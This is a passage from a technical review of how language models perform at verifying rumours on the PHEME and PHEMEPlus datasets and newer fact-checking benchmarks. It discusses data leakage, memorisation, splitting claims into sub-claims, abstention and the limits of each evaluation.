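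The scores for older systems are also surprisingly high. TD-RvNN, trained on PHEME, has a macro F1 of 0.677 here, but Kochkina and colleagues measured 0.297 when they trained and tested it on separate PHEME events. RumourEval took many of its threads from PHEME, so unless someone removed the shared threads, the training data included some of the test rumours.

### Deductive and abductive cases

Giving the model articles turns the task into one of reading and inference. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, an expanded version of their 2024 study of ChatGPT, asked what kind of inference each rumour requires. They distinguish two:

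- **Deductive:** the verdict follows directly from the evidence. One tweet reported that schools in Dammartin-en-Goële had closed and that residents had been told to stay indoors, and the article text reported both.
- **Abductive:** the evidence is incomplete, and the reader chooses the most plausible explanation. For a claim that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, the evidence described only Neptune's long seasons. The annotators accepted the claim because the two planets are probably alike in this respect.

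The boundary is not sharp. The Dammartin tweet also described the town as "like warzone", which no sentence in the evidence confirms, but the example still counts as deductive.

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence that nine doctoral students had labelled. The pairs came from three datasets, 500 from each. VitaminC has claims and evidence from Wikipedia, CLIMATE-FEVER pairs climate claims found online with Wikipedia text, and PHEMEPlus pairs tweets with news. The researchers left out unverified rumours, so the models only had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. They used five kinds of prompt. Some asked only for a verdict, others asked for an explanation first, and some included worked examples.

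The table gives the range of macro F1 over all 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the average error rates.

| Source | Evidence per claim | Macro F1 | Errors, deductive | Errors, abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | About 1 sentence | 0.85–0.90 | 10% | 32% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | About 8 sentences | 0.70–0.92 | 16% | 49% |
| PHEMEPlus | About 8 sentences | 0.69–0.76 | 20% | 45% |

On deductive cases, the models made twice as many errors with PHEMEPlus as with VitaminC. PHEMEPlus's longer evidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because CLIMATE-FEVER's evidence is just as long and led to fewer errors. According to Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, the models' mistakes on PHEMEPlus came mainly from focusing on one part of the claim or evidence and missing how the two related. This can easily happen when a tweet makes several statements.

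They conclude that language models consistently fail at abductive reasoning. For PHEMEPlus the evidence is limited, since only 36 of the 500 pairs are abductive. Models got 14 of these wrong with the best prompts and 19 with the worst. Even so, no model did better than always answering "supported", which would also have produced 14 errors, since 22 of the claims are supported and 14 refuted. On CLIMATE-FEVER's 102 abductive pairs, the same constant answer would be wrong 14% of the time, while the models were wrong on 21% to 58%.

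The models seem to have tended not to accept a claim on partial evidence, which is often the right approach in a newsroom. Whether they "failed" depends on whether a reader should accept the claim about Pluto. Not guessing where annotators had to guess isn't obviously a reasoning error, but the test allowed only two answers.

Asking models for an explanation before the verdict made little difference on PHEMEPlus, changing macro F1 by at most 0.04 in either direction. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest score, 0.76, when it was given worked examples and not asked for an explanation.

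### Splitting a rumour into sub-claims

If models overlook parts of a tweet, one remedy is to check each part separately. Akhter and colleagues tested this on the PHEMEPlus rumours that make several statements. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to split 399 rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and checked by hand that each was worth verifying and made sense alone. Three doctoral students then read the articles, labelled every sub-claim, and marked the shortest set of sentences that justified the label.

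A sub-claim counted as "true" if even one passage supported it and no other passage opposed it, so a single article repeating an early mistake could make a sub-claim count as "true". The annotators agreed closely on 300 sub-claims that they labelled independently (0.81 on a scale that corrects for chance).

The Germanwings tweet about 148 people on board, which the journalists labelled true, splits into four:

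| Sub-claim | Evidence the annotators marked | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Germanwings Airbus has crashed | A minister's statement that there were no survivors | True |
| It was carrying 148 people | A report of 144 passengers and six crew | False |
| It crashed in southern France | A report naming southern France | True |
| It was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf | A report naming both cities | True |

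The judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model of moderate size, which received no training on PHEME. It had to label the whole rumour true or false in three main set-ups:

1. **Whole rumour.** The prompt contains the tweet and all the selected article text. The model has to notice for itself that the articles give 150 deaths, and decide whether the difference matters.
2. **Sub-claims with repeated articles.** The prompt lists the four sub-claims with their labels, and repeats the full article text after each one. The model learns that the number is wrong but has to find the reason in a long block of text, which it receives four times.
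3. **Sub-claims with matched evidence.** Each sub-claim comes with its label and only the sentences marked for it. The model can see at once that 144 and six make 150.

In the second and third set-ups, the model still has to decide whether one false detail out of four makes the rumour false. Its instructions are to weigh sub-claims by importance, which here should lead to "true".

Akhter and colleagues dropped the unverified rumours for this task. Going by their published proportions, 193 true and 81 false rumours remained. Always answering "true" would give a macro F1 of 0.413, and guessing in proportion to the labels would give about 0.5. The next table adds versions without sub-claim labels and versions that use labels predicted by Qwen3-14B or by the researchers' graph model of tweets and articles.

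| Input to Qwen3-14B | No sub-claim labels | Correct labels | Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | Labels predicted by the graph model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour | 0.564 | – | – | – |
| Sub-claims, repeated articles | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.442 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.584 |

Splitting a claim into parts raised macro F1 by 0.063 over the whole-rumour prompt when the parts had correct labels and matched evidence, a statistically significant gain. With correct labels but repeated articles, the gain was 0.023 and was significant in only one of the two tests. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only if each part has its own evidence and a reliable label.

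The prompt with matched evidence but no labels scored slightly below the whole-rumour prompt. The improvement appeared only when people had both found the right sentences and judged every sub-claim, which is most of the work of verification. A newsroom therefore could not reproduce the 0.627 automatically. It could not reproduce the 0.596 for predicted labels with matched evidence either, because people had marked the sentences there too.

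The score of 0.627 is also low for a model given the correct label for every sub-claim. One reason may be that the sub-claim labels, which are based on the articles, were judged separately from the journalists' verdicts on the rumours. The rumours have 2.9 sub-claims on average, so the 81 false rumours should contain about 240, but only about 97 sub-claims in the whole dataset are labelled false. Most sub-claims of a typical false rumour must therefore be true or unsettled according to the articles, so even perfect sub-claim labels often don't indicate the journalists' verdict.

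On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated articles without labels. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, macro F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be due to chance. Before splitting, Qwen3-14B scored far better on both datasets than its 0.564 on PHEMEPlus.

### Wrong verdicts and abstentions

The lowest scores in the table, 0.434 and 0.442, come from combining repeated articles with predicted labels. Of the set-ups that use labels, only this one could run without human help, and it did worse than guessing. Akhter and colleagues attribute the low scores to error propagation, in which the model relies on a wrong sub-claim label and can't easily find the sentence that would correct it.

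They also argue that wrongly labelling a sub-claim does more harm than abstaining, because it adds misleading information as well as removing correct information. Suppose a simple rule adds one point for each true sub-claim, subtracts one for each false sub-claim and ignores unverified ones. For the Germanwings tweet, the correct labels give 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the verdict is "true". If the predictor abstains on the first sub-claim, the total is 1 and the verdict is still "true". If it wrongly labels that sub-claim false, the total is 0 and the rule gives no verdict. Qwen3-14B doesn't follow such a rule, but a wrong label in its prompt can mislead it in the same way.

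If a rumour is false because of a single sub-claim, a predictor that abstains and leaves that sub-claim unverified makes the rumour look true.

The graph model left 35% of the sub-claims unverified, and Qwen3-14B left only 16%. When they predicted true or false for sub-claims labelled true or false, they were right about equally often (63% and 65%). If abstaining protected the final verdict, the graph model's labels should have led to better results. The results were slightly better with repeated articles (0.442 against 0.434) and slightly worse with matched evidence (0.584 against 0.596), but both differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. This experiment therefore doesn't confirm the argument for abstaining, although the argument is sound in principle.

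The scores are also hard to compare, because the runs with correct labels used all the data, while those with predicted labels apparently used only a small test split. It has 78 rumours, of which 55 are labelled true or false and just 16 are false. This difference may explain an odd result. With repeated articles, adding correct labels raised the score by only 0.006, as if the model hardly used them. Imperfect labels should then do little harm, yet the score with them was about 0.15 lower. Running every version on the same rumours would show how much of the drop is real.

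The other problem is that the published error rates for the two predictors imply that 51 of the 240 test sub-claims are false and 117 true, while the paper's label distribution implies about 21 false and 143 true. The shares implied by the error rates (21% false and 49% true) almost exactly match those of the whole rumours in the test split. Somebody may have scored the predictions against the parent rumours' labels by mistake. If so, a predictor would have been marked wrong for correctly calling the Germanwings passenger number false.

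### Recognising rumours is a different test

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (February 2026) tested language models on PHEME for rumour detection, not verification. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3 recognised only 16% to 42% of the rumours, depending on the event. Qwen-Plus had the opposite bias in the same test, tending to label non-rumours as rumours.

| Event | DeepSeek-V3, rumours recognised | DeepSeek-V3, non-rumours recognised | Qwen-Plus, rumours recognised | Qwen-Plus, non-rumours recognised |
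|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 16% | 83% | 92% | 22% |
| Ferguson | 42% | 90% | 89% | 35% |
| Germanwings crash | 23% | 92% | 94% | 19% |
| Ottawa shooting | 17% | 88% | 91% | 27% |
| Sydney siege | 33% | 78% | 87% | 31% |

Weighting these rates by the number of threads gives an overall accuracy of about 65% for DeepSeek-V3 and about 48% for Qwen-Plus. Always answering "non-rumour" would give 66%. Pooled balanced accuracy is about 55% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Qwen-Plus, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models were only a little better than guessing, and they differed mainly in which answer they gave more often.

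Part of the failure comes from the word "rumour". In the paper's example error, a tweet reported ten people dead in the Charlie Hebdo shooting. When asked whether the tweet was spreading a rumour, the model answered no, because the attack had really happened. The paper attributes the error to the model overlooking that the final death toll was twelve. But the model also took "rumour" to mean "falsehood", which is not PHEME's definition, and judged the tweet using later information. A model that did this consistently would miss every true rumour, even with all the facts. A fairer test would explain PHEME's definition in the prompt and give the time of the tweet.

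The paper's full system uses the language model to assist a trained graph network. DeepSeek-V3 reads each path from the source tweet down to a reply and estimates the probability that the source is a rumour. When an estimate is high, the system adds links to the graph, which the network then classifies. The best version was 87.6% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the language model. Both figures come from a random split that mixes events, so they can't be compared with results from leave-one-event-out testing.

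### Which scores can be compared

The next table lists tests of prompted models, none of which had been trained on PHEME's labels. It includes only tests whose rumours and labels are clear enough for us to calculate or report a baseline.

| Test | Task and labels | Evidence in the prompt | Items | Score | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* | Verification, two or three labels | None | 28 | Accuracy 0.357–0.714 | 0.571 |
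| Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues | Verification, true or false | Selected article text | 500 | Macro F1 0.69–0.76 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B on whole rumours, in Akhter and colleagues | Verification, true or false | Articles | 274 | Macro F1 0.564 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-14B on sub-claims, in Akhter and colleagues | Verification, three labels | Articles | 240 | Macro F1 0.569 | 0.249 |
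| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection* | Detection, rumour or non-rumour | None in the printed example | 5,802 | Accuracy about 0.65 and 0.48 | 0.660 |

The sub-claims give the fairest comparison between a language model and trained systems, because all of them were given the same test. Qwen3-14B scored 0.569 without training, compared with 0.458 for the graph model, the best of the trained systems. The trained systems had only 929 sub-claims to learn from, so the gap may be due as much to the shortage of data as to the language model's ability to reason.

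The macro F1 scores on the two true-or-false tests are not directly comparable, even though the tests have similar proportions of labels. Akhter and colleagues chose only rumours with several statements, while the 500 rumours in the 2025 study had evidence that annotators considered sufficient for a verdict. The models also differ, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.564 and 0.76 is due to the model. The knowledge-graph system's 0.595 on true and false rumours is not directly comparable either, because it came from a larger, less selected set and from leave-one-event-out testing.

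The studies also treat wrong details differently. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues use another tweet about 148 people on the Germanwings flight as an example of a claim that the evidence refutes, because 150 died. Akhter and colleagues' tweet has the same wrong number but counts as true. A model that rejected any claim with a factual error would get only the first tweet right.

No known test measures how well a frontier model of late 2026 verifies rumours from PHEME or PHEMEPlus. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used claims from PHEME with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it measured how often misleading arrangements of true posts persuaded the models, not how accurately they verified the claims.

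## What these datasets cannot show about language-model fact checkers

A frontier model of late 2026 might well label most PHEMEPlus rumours correctly. That result wouldn't show whether the labels were based on the articles or on training data that covered how the events ended. It would also be little evidence of how accurate a model would be on other events, on other kinds of claim, or when it has to find its own evidence.

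### What a model already remembers

The language models that researchers have prompted with PHEME rumours learned partly from text written years after the events. That text probably includes encyclopaedia entries and official findings about all five large events, and it may include PHEME itself, since the dataset's labels are public. An evidence cut-off controls only which articles go into the prompt, so it does not remove what the model learned in training.

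Remembering the labels would raise a model's score, while remembering the events could raise or lower it. A model that knew Michael Essien never had Ebola would get that rumour right without reading any evidence. But a model that knew 150 people died in the Germanwings crash might reject a tweet that gave the number as 148, even though the journalists labelled it true. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the score therefore wouldn't correct for memory.

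The simplest way to test whether a model relies on memory is to withhold the evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models only the text of a claim and asked for a verdict of "supports" or "refutes". Accuracy was 0.53 to 0.64 on HOVER and 0.61 to 0.64 on FEVEROUS, two sets of claims based on Wikipedia, and 0.72 to 0.83 on CLIMATE-FEVER. Adding the evidence raised accuracy by 0.14 to 0.20 on FEVEROUS but by only 0.01 to 0.08 on CLIMATE-FEVER. Someone who saw only the CLIMATE-FEVER scores with evidence might therefore wrongly attribute them to careful reading. Memory doesn't fully explain the scores without evidence either, because the published precision and recall figures imply that about 72% of the CLIMATE-FEVER claims have the same label, so always giving that label would match the weakest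 model's accuracy.

The closest thing on PHEME to a test without article text is the test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RumourEval's 28 test rumours, which are too few to measure what the models remember. Akhter and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B article text in every version of their test, so their results don't show what the model would have scored without it.

Another test supplies the evidence and then takes it away. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and did this four times. A model that relied on the document should switch to "not enough information" once the decisive sentences are gone. The measure is the share of its original accuracy that the model keeps:

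$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is accuracy with the full document and $a_r$ is accuracy after $r$ rounds of deletion, still scored against the original label. A low value means the verdicts depended on the evidence. The table gives results for FEVER.

| Model | Accuracy with full document | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
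| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with missing evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Some of the accuracy kept after one deletion is legitimate, because a document may support a claim in several places. The results after four deletions are stronger evidence that models are answering from memory. On Check-COVID, a set of COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 3% of its accuracy after four deletions, compared with 22% on the Wikipedia-based FEVER. Models may remember facts from Wikipedia better.

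Ordinary fine-tuning produced the model that was most accurate and least dependent on its evidence. Its training data contained only supported and refuted claims with the evidence present, so the correct answer was never "not enough information". The version in the last row also trained on a copy of each claim with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer.

A stricter test would change the facts, for example by renaming the airline and the cities in a Germanwings tweet and its articles, and check whether a model's score fell. Changing names may not be enough, since an airliner that crashed in the French Alps with 150 people on board is recognisable without them. A better test would also change the outcome, for instance by rewriting the articles about the Sydney siege so that police confirm an ISIS flag. A model that relied on the articles rather than on memory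 would then change its verdict. No known study has run either this test or the deletion test on PHEME or PHEMEPlus.

### Claims newer than the model

The most realistic remedy is to test a model on events that happened after its training, which PHEME can't supply. Even then, a new claim may rest on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims from fact-checks of late 2025. It asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim without searching, then compared their evidence with the evidence in the human fact-checker's article. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence was similar enough to exceed the threshold on all three of the paper's measures, which suggests that the model already knew the relevant facts. One such claim, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that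 a walrus could sleep, which had happened in 2022.

When the models could search the web, their macro F1 was 2 to 11 percentage points higher on these familiar claims than on the others. The difference was statistically significant for four of the six models. Memory may not explain all of the difference, because well-documented facts are also easier to find.

He and colleagues then kept only the 154 claims that none of the models seemed to know about. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, at 0.559, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64%. Always answering "refuted" would have been 68% accurate. This is a weak result for models with live web search, though 154 claims is a small sample.

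Comparing a model's scores on older and newer claims is less informative, because the claims also differ in other ways. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) report that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. But in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that most systems did better on newer claims. The winning system scored 0.727 on claims from after January 2025, when its language model's training data ended, and 0.533 on older ones. Only 22 claims were from after that date, and Cao and colleagues suspect that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

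The best defence of PHEMEPlus on this point is that models get low scores on it. Qwen3-14B had a macro F1 of only 0.564 on whole rumours, so whatever it had memorised about these events did not help it much. Background knowledge is also a proper part of fact-checking. Another claim that He and colleagues used was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, and a model can use his year of birth and the minimum age for senators to show that he would be ineligible. Memorisation is a bigger problem when a score is high, because the score might come from recall that would not help with rumours about a new event.

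### Five events are a small sample

A language model needs no training events, so researchers can test it on all five large events at once. But with only five events, a single one can change a result considerably.

One example is the effect of adding articles to RoBERTa, the most encouraging result from the 2022 experiments. The average gain in macro F1 per event was 0.039, but leaving out Germanwings would cut it to 0.018, and leaving out Ottawa would raise it to 0.062. If the five events were a random sample of breaking news, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average gain would be

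$$0.039 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.065}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.039 \pm 0.081$$

where 0.065 is the standard deviation of the five changes and 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. The interval runs from −0.042 to 0.120, so the data are compatible with articles doing slight harm or a lot of good. Even a gain on every event would not be conclusive by itself. If articles made no difference and each event were equally likely to go up or down, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16.

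The number of tweets makes accuracy estimates look more precise than they are, because the labels come from about 234 verdicts on stories and a language model will often give similar tweets the same answer. For an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,972 independent rumours but about 6 with 234. The true margin is probably larger, because some stories have dozens of threads and stories from the same event have much in common.

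Researchers can reduce some of this uncertainty by comparing two systems on the same rumours, as Akhter and colleagues did, and by resampling whole stories instead of tweets when they calculate the margin. This makes it easier to tell which system is better on these five events, but it can't show how either would do on other kinds of events, such as an earthquake or an election.

### What the collection leaves out

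Four of the five large events in PHEME involved gunmen or a police shooting, and the fifth was an air crash. The tweets are almost all in English, and most had at least 100 retweets when the researchers selected them. The dataset therefore can't show how well a model handles a rumour in Hausa, a claim about vaccine side effects, or a post that only a few people have seen.

Pictures and video are another gap. Some PHEME tweets have pictures, but the systems described so far work with text. Akhter and colleagues left out tweets with images because splitting them into sub-claims produced nonsense, and removed evidence that consisted only of images. Rothermel and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 80% of fact-checked claims involve images or video. PHEME also predates realistic AI-generated video, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises such video as fake.

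The gap may matter less for the questions people ask AI assistants. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests to Grok, the assistant on X (formerly Twitter), from January and February 2026. Among the requests with an answer, 89.8% were about whether a post's claim was true and only 5% about whether an image or video was authentic. These figures are compatible with the 80%, since a post can include a picture that nobody disputes.

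PHEME also has a more even mix of true and false claims than most newer collections, because its journalists labelled true rumours along with false ones. Professional fact-checkers mainly write about falsehoods, so datasets built from their articles have few true claims. In AVerImaTeC, the dataset of claims with images that Cao and colleagues used, 95% of the training claims are refuted. Rothermel and colleagues found that about 0.3% of published fact-checks concerned claims that were accurate and not misleading, so they had language models rewrite false claims as true ones.

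A mix of true and false claims seems closer to what people doubt. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts in Wack and Warren's study and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok can be wrong, but a model could score well on a test of almost only false claims by judging every claim false.

### Evidence that comes with the claim

A system tested on PHEMEPlus doesn't have to decide what to search for or when to stop. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter, using one small open model and 293 claims from FEVER, its sequel FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. They first let the model search a small store containing only evidence selected by annotators. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when they replaced that store with the full collections, which held about twenty million Wikipedia passages and all the archived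 web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. The researchers tried systems that asked follow-up questions, planned several searches or chose their own tools. None clearly did better than a single search, and with the small stores they made two to nine times as many calls to the model.

PHEMEPlus falls between these two conditions. Its articles come from an automatic search and may be irrelevant, but there are at most ten per rumour.

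Pavlíček and colleagues also provide the best argument for supplying evidence. With the small stores, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that should have had a definite verdict, although 33 of them had complete evidence in the prompt. In another case, the model wrote that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information". A test with fixed evidence can expose such errors, which might be mistaken for search failures in an end-to-end test. Akhter and colleagues fixed the evidence for much the same reason, and they list the lack of realism as a limitation.

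The position of the evidence in a prompt can also affect a model's accuracy. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence at different points and filled the rest of the prompt with an encyclopaedia passage about llamas. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or the end. In one of the worst cases, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on CLIMATE-FEVER fell from 0.83 with the claim alone to 0.44 when the evidence came four fifths of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. A model given ten whole articles about the Sydney siege might similarly miss a decisive sentence in the eighth.

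PHEMEPlus also has one fixed set of articles for each rumour, so it can't show whether a model would withdraw a verdict when a newspaper corrected its report. The usual score doesn't show whether the model weighed its sources either, because a correct answer based on an unreliable article counts as much as one based on a police statement.

### Knowing when not to answer

Both recent studies of language models on PHEMEPlus left out the "unverified" rumours in their tests on whole rumours. This makes a test simpler, but it also removes any penalty for answering too confidently. Suppose one system always answers "true" or "false" and is right on 80% of the 1,401 rumours in PHEME-5 with those labels. Another is right on 75% of them but also recognises 60% of the unverified ones. The first scores higher if the test excludes unverified rumours, but on all 1,972 rumours its accuracy is 57%, compared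 with 71% for the second.

Akhter and colleagues dropped the "unverified" rumours because the retrieved articles typically didn't support that label. They acknowledge that dropping them may understate the value of a model that can express uncertainty. The decision is understandable, because a model that answered "true" might be reading the articles correctly, and keeping the label would penalise some of these good answers. But without these rumours, the evaluation doesn't measure overconfidence.

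Other datasets suggest that overconfidence is common. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, asked people to judge claims using only the evidence the competing systems had found. When people thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. The small model in Pavlíček and colleagues' study often made the opposite mistake, abstaining even when given complete evidence. A useful test has to catch both errors, so it must include claims with sufficient evidence as well as claims without it.

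### How newer benchmarks compare

AVeriTeC addresses several of these limits. Its claims come from fact-checkers' articles. Systems have to find evidence and label each claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A correct verdict counts only if the system also found adequate evidence.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition. The competition's automatic measure of evidence quality hardly correlated with human judgement, so for the 2025 round the organisers replaced it with a language model that checks how many of the facts in the annotators' evidence a system has found. Systems in that round also had to run on a single graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The 2026 round used AVerImaTeC's claims with images. In the table,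 the He and colleagues row covers only the 154 claims that seemed unfamiliar to all six models.

| Test set | Claims | Date of claims | Evidence | Most common label | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 1,000 | 2024 | A store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim | Refuted, 72% | 0.332 |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | 352 | Mid-2023 to March 2025 | A store of web text and images, or the team's own search | Refuted, 78% | 0.546 |
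| He and colleagues | 154 | Late 2025 | Live web search | Refuted, 68% | 0.559 |

The scores aren't comparable. He and colleagues report macro F1, while the other two are accuracies that count a verdict only if the system found enough of the reference facts. The threshold was more than half in 2025 but 0.3 in 2026. The 2026 round also allowed large commercial models, which the two top teams used. The measure of evidence quality isn't settled either. In 2026, its correlation with human ratings of how much evidence a system had found was only about 0.3, compared with 0.5 between the human raters.

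These competitions test search more realistically than PHEMEPlus does, but they still make it easier than it would be in a newsroom. The organisers built the 2025 store partly with search queries based on the annotators' questions and answers. When they checked 20 claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, and using the full set of queries found it for 19.

Test claims also do not stay new for long. The 2025 winner used Qwen3, whose training data probably ran to March 2025, after all of the test claims had appeared. To address this problem, VeriTaS's creators plan to add claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028. The dataset has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, in 54 languages and with images and video. Systems rate each claim on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score is the average squared error. Calling a completely false claim completely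 true therefore adds four times as much error as answering 0, which means "not enough information". PHEME's usual measures count both errors equally.

No system has done well at recognising insufficient evidence. In the 2025 AVeriTeC round, none scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" claims. In 2026, the winner scored 0 on them and the runner-up 0.05, although there were only about 20 such claims.

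None of these benchmarks follows an event as it unfolds. They contain claims that fact-checkers later chose to investigate, most of which are false. PHEME still has the advantage of showing what people were sharing and replying to before the facts were known.

### AI assistants in everyday use

People sent the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity about 1.56 million English-language requests to fact-check posts between February and September 2025, according to a study by Renault and colleagues (2026) cited by Wack and Warren. Grok usually answers within seconds. Human corrections are much rarer. In Wack and Warren's main sample, only 3.3% of the posts that users had questioned displayed a note from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced correction system. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those that receive notes.

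These studies cover posts on all subjects, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 reports an assistant's error rate during breaking news alone. The best available figure on accuracy comes from Renault and colleagues, who had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

The fact-checkers disagreed with each other nearly as often as they disagreed with Grok, so either many of the posts had no clear verdict or the rating scale left too much to judgement. The 42% therefore can't be read as an error rate. The similar rates also don't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional, because the two could disagree with a fact-checker equally often while making very different mistakes.

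Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts with Perplexity's. On the posts Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones, so Grok was probably not answering at random. But both assistants may rely on the same web pages, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

How Grok answered is easier to assess. It named or linked to a source in only 30.4% of its answers. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no basis. Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts it answered and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%. A language model sorted the answers into these categories, and it tended to label answers "mixed" more often than human coders did.

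PHEMEPlus could have revealed some of these weaknesses in advance. A test with supplied articles should expose an assistant that misreads an article about a shooting. It could also show that a model rarely declines to answer, provided the researchers kept some rumours that the articles leave open. PHEMEPlus could not have revealed the missing sources, because its usual score depends only on the verdict. It also couldn't show which posts professional fact-checkers would disagree about, because it has only one label for each rumour. And a test that supplies the articles cannot detect wrong answers caused by a poor search.

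### What the datasets can still test

PHEMEPlus remains useful for testing whether a model can compare a messy tweet with several news reports. Researchers can also change one part of a system, such as how it selects sentences, while keeping the rumours and articles the same.

Researchers could use the sub-claims that Akhter and colleagues labelled to better test whether a model answers from memory or abstains when it lacks evidence. They could ask the model about a claim with the articles supplied, then delete the sentences that the annotators marked as evidence and ask again, much as Deng and colleagues did with other datasets. For the claim that the Germanwings plane carried 148 people, they would delete the report of 144 passengers and six crew. They would also need to find and delete any other sentence that gave the number, such as one reporting 150 deaths. A model that still answered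 "false" would probably be relying on memory, whereas a careful fact checker would change its answer to "unverified".

The original PHEME threads preserve the order in which people reacted to a rumour, including questions and corrections posted before anyone had settled it. Researchers could show a model a thread a few replies at a time and record when it changes its verdict. This would show whether the model reacts to new facts in the replies or only to the number of people repeating the claim, although its memory of the event could still affect its answers.
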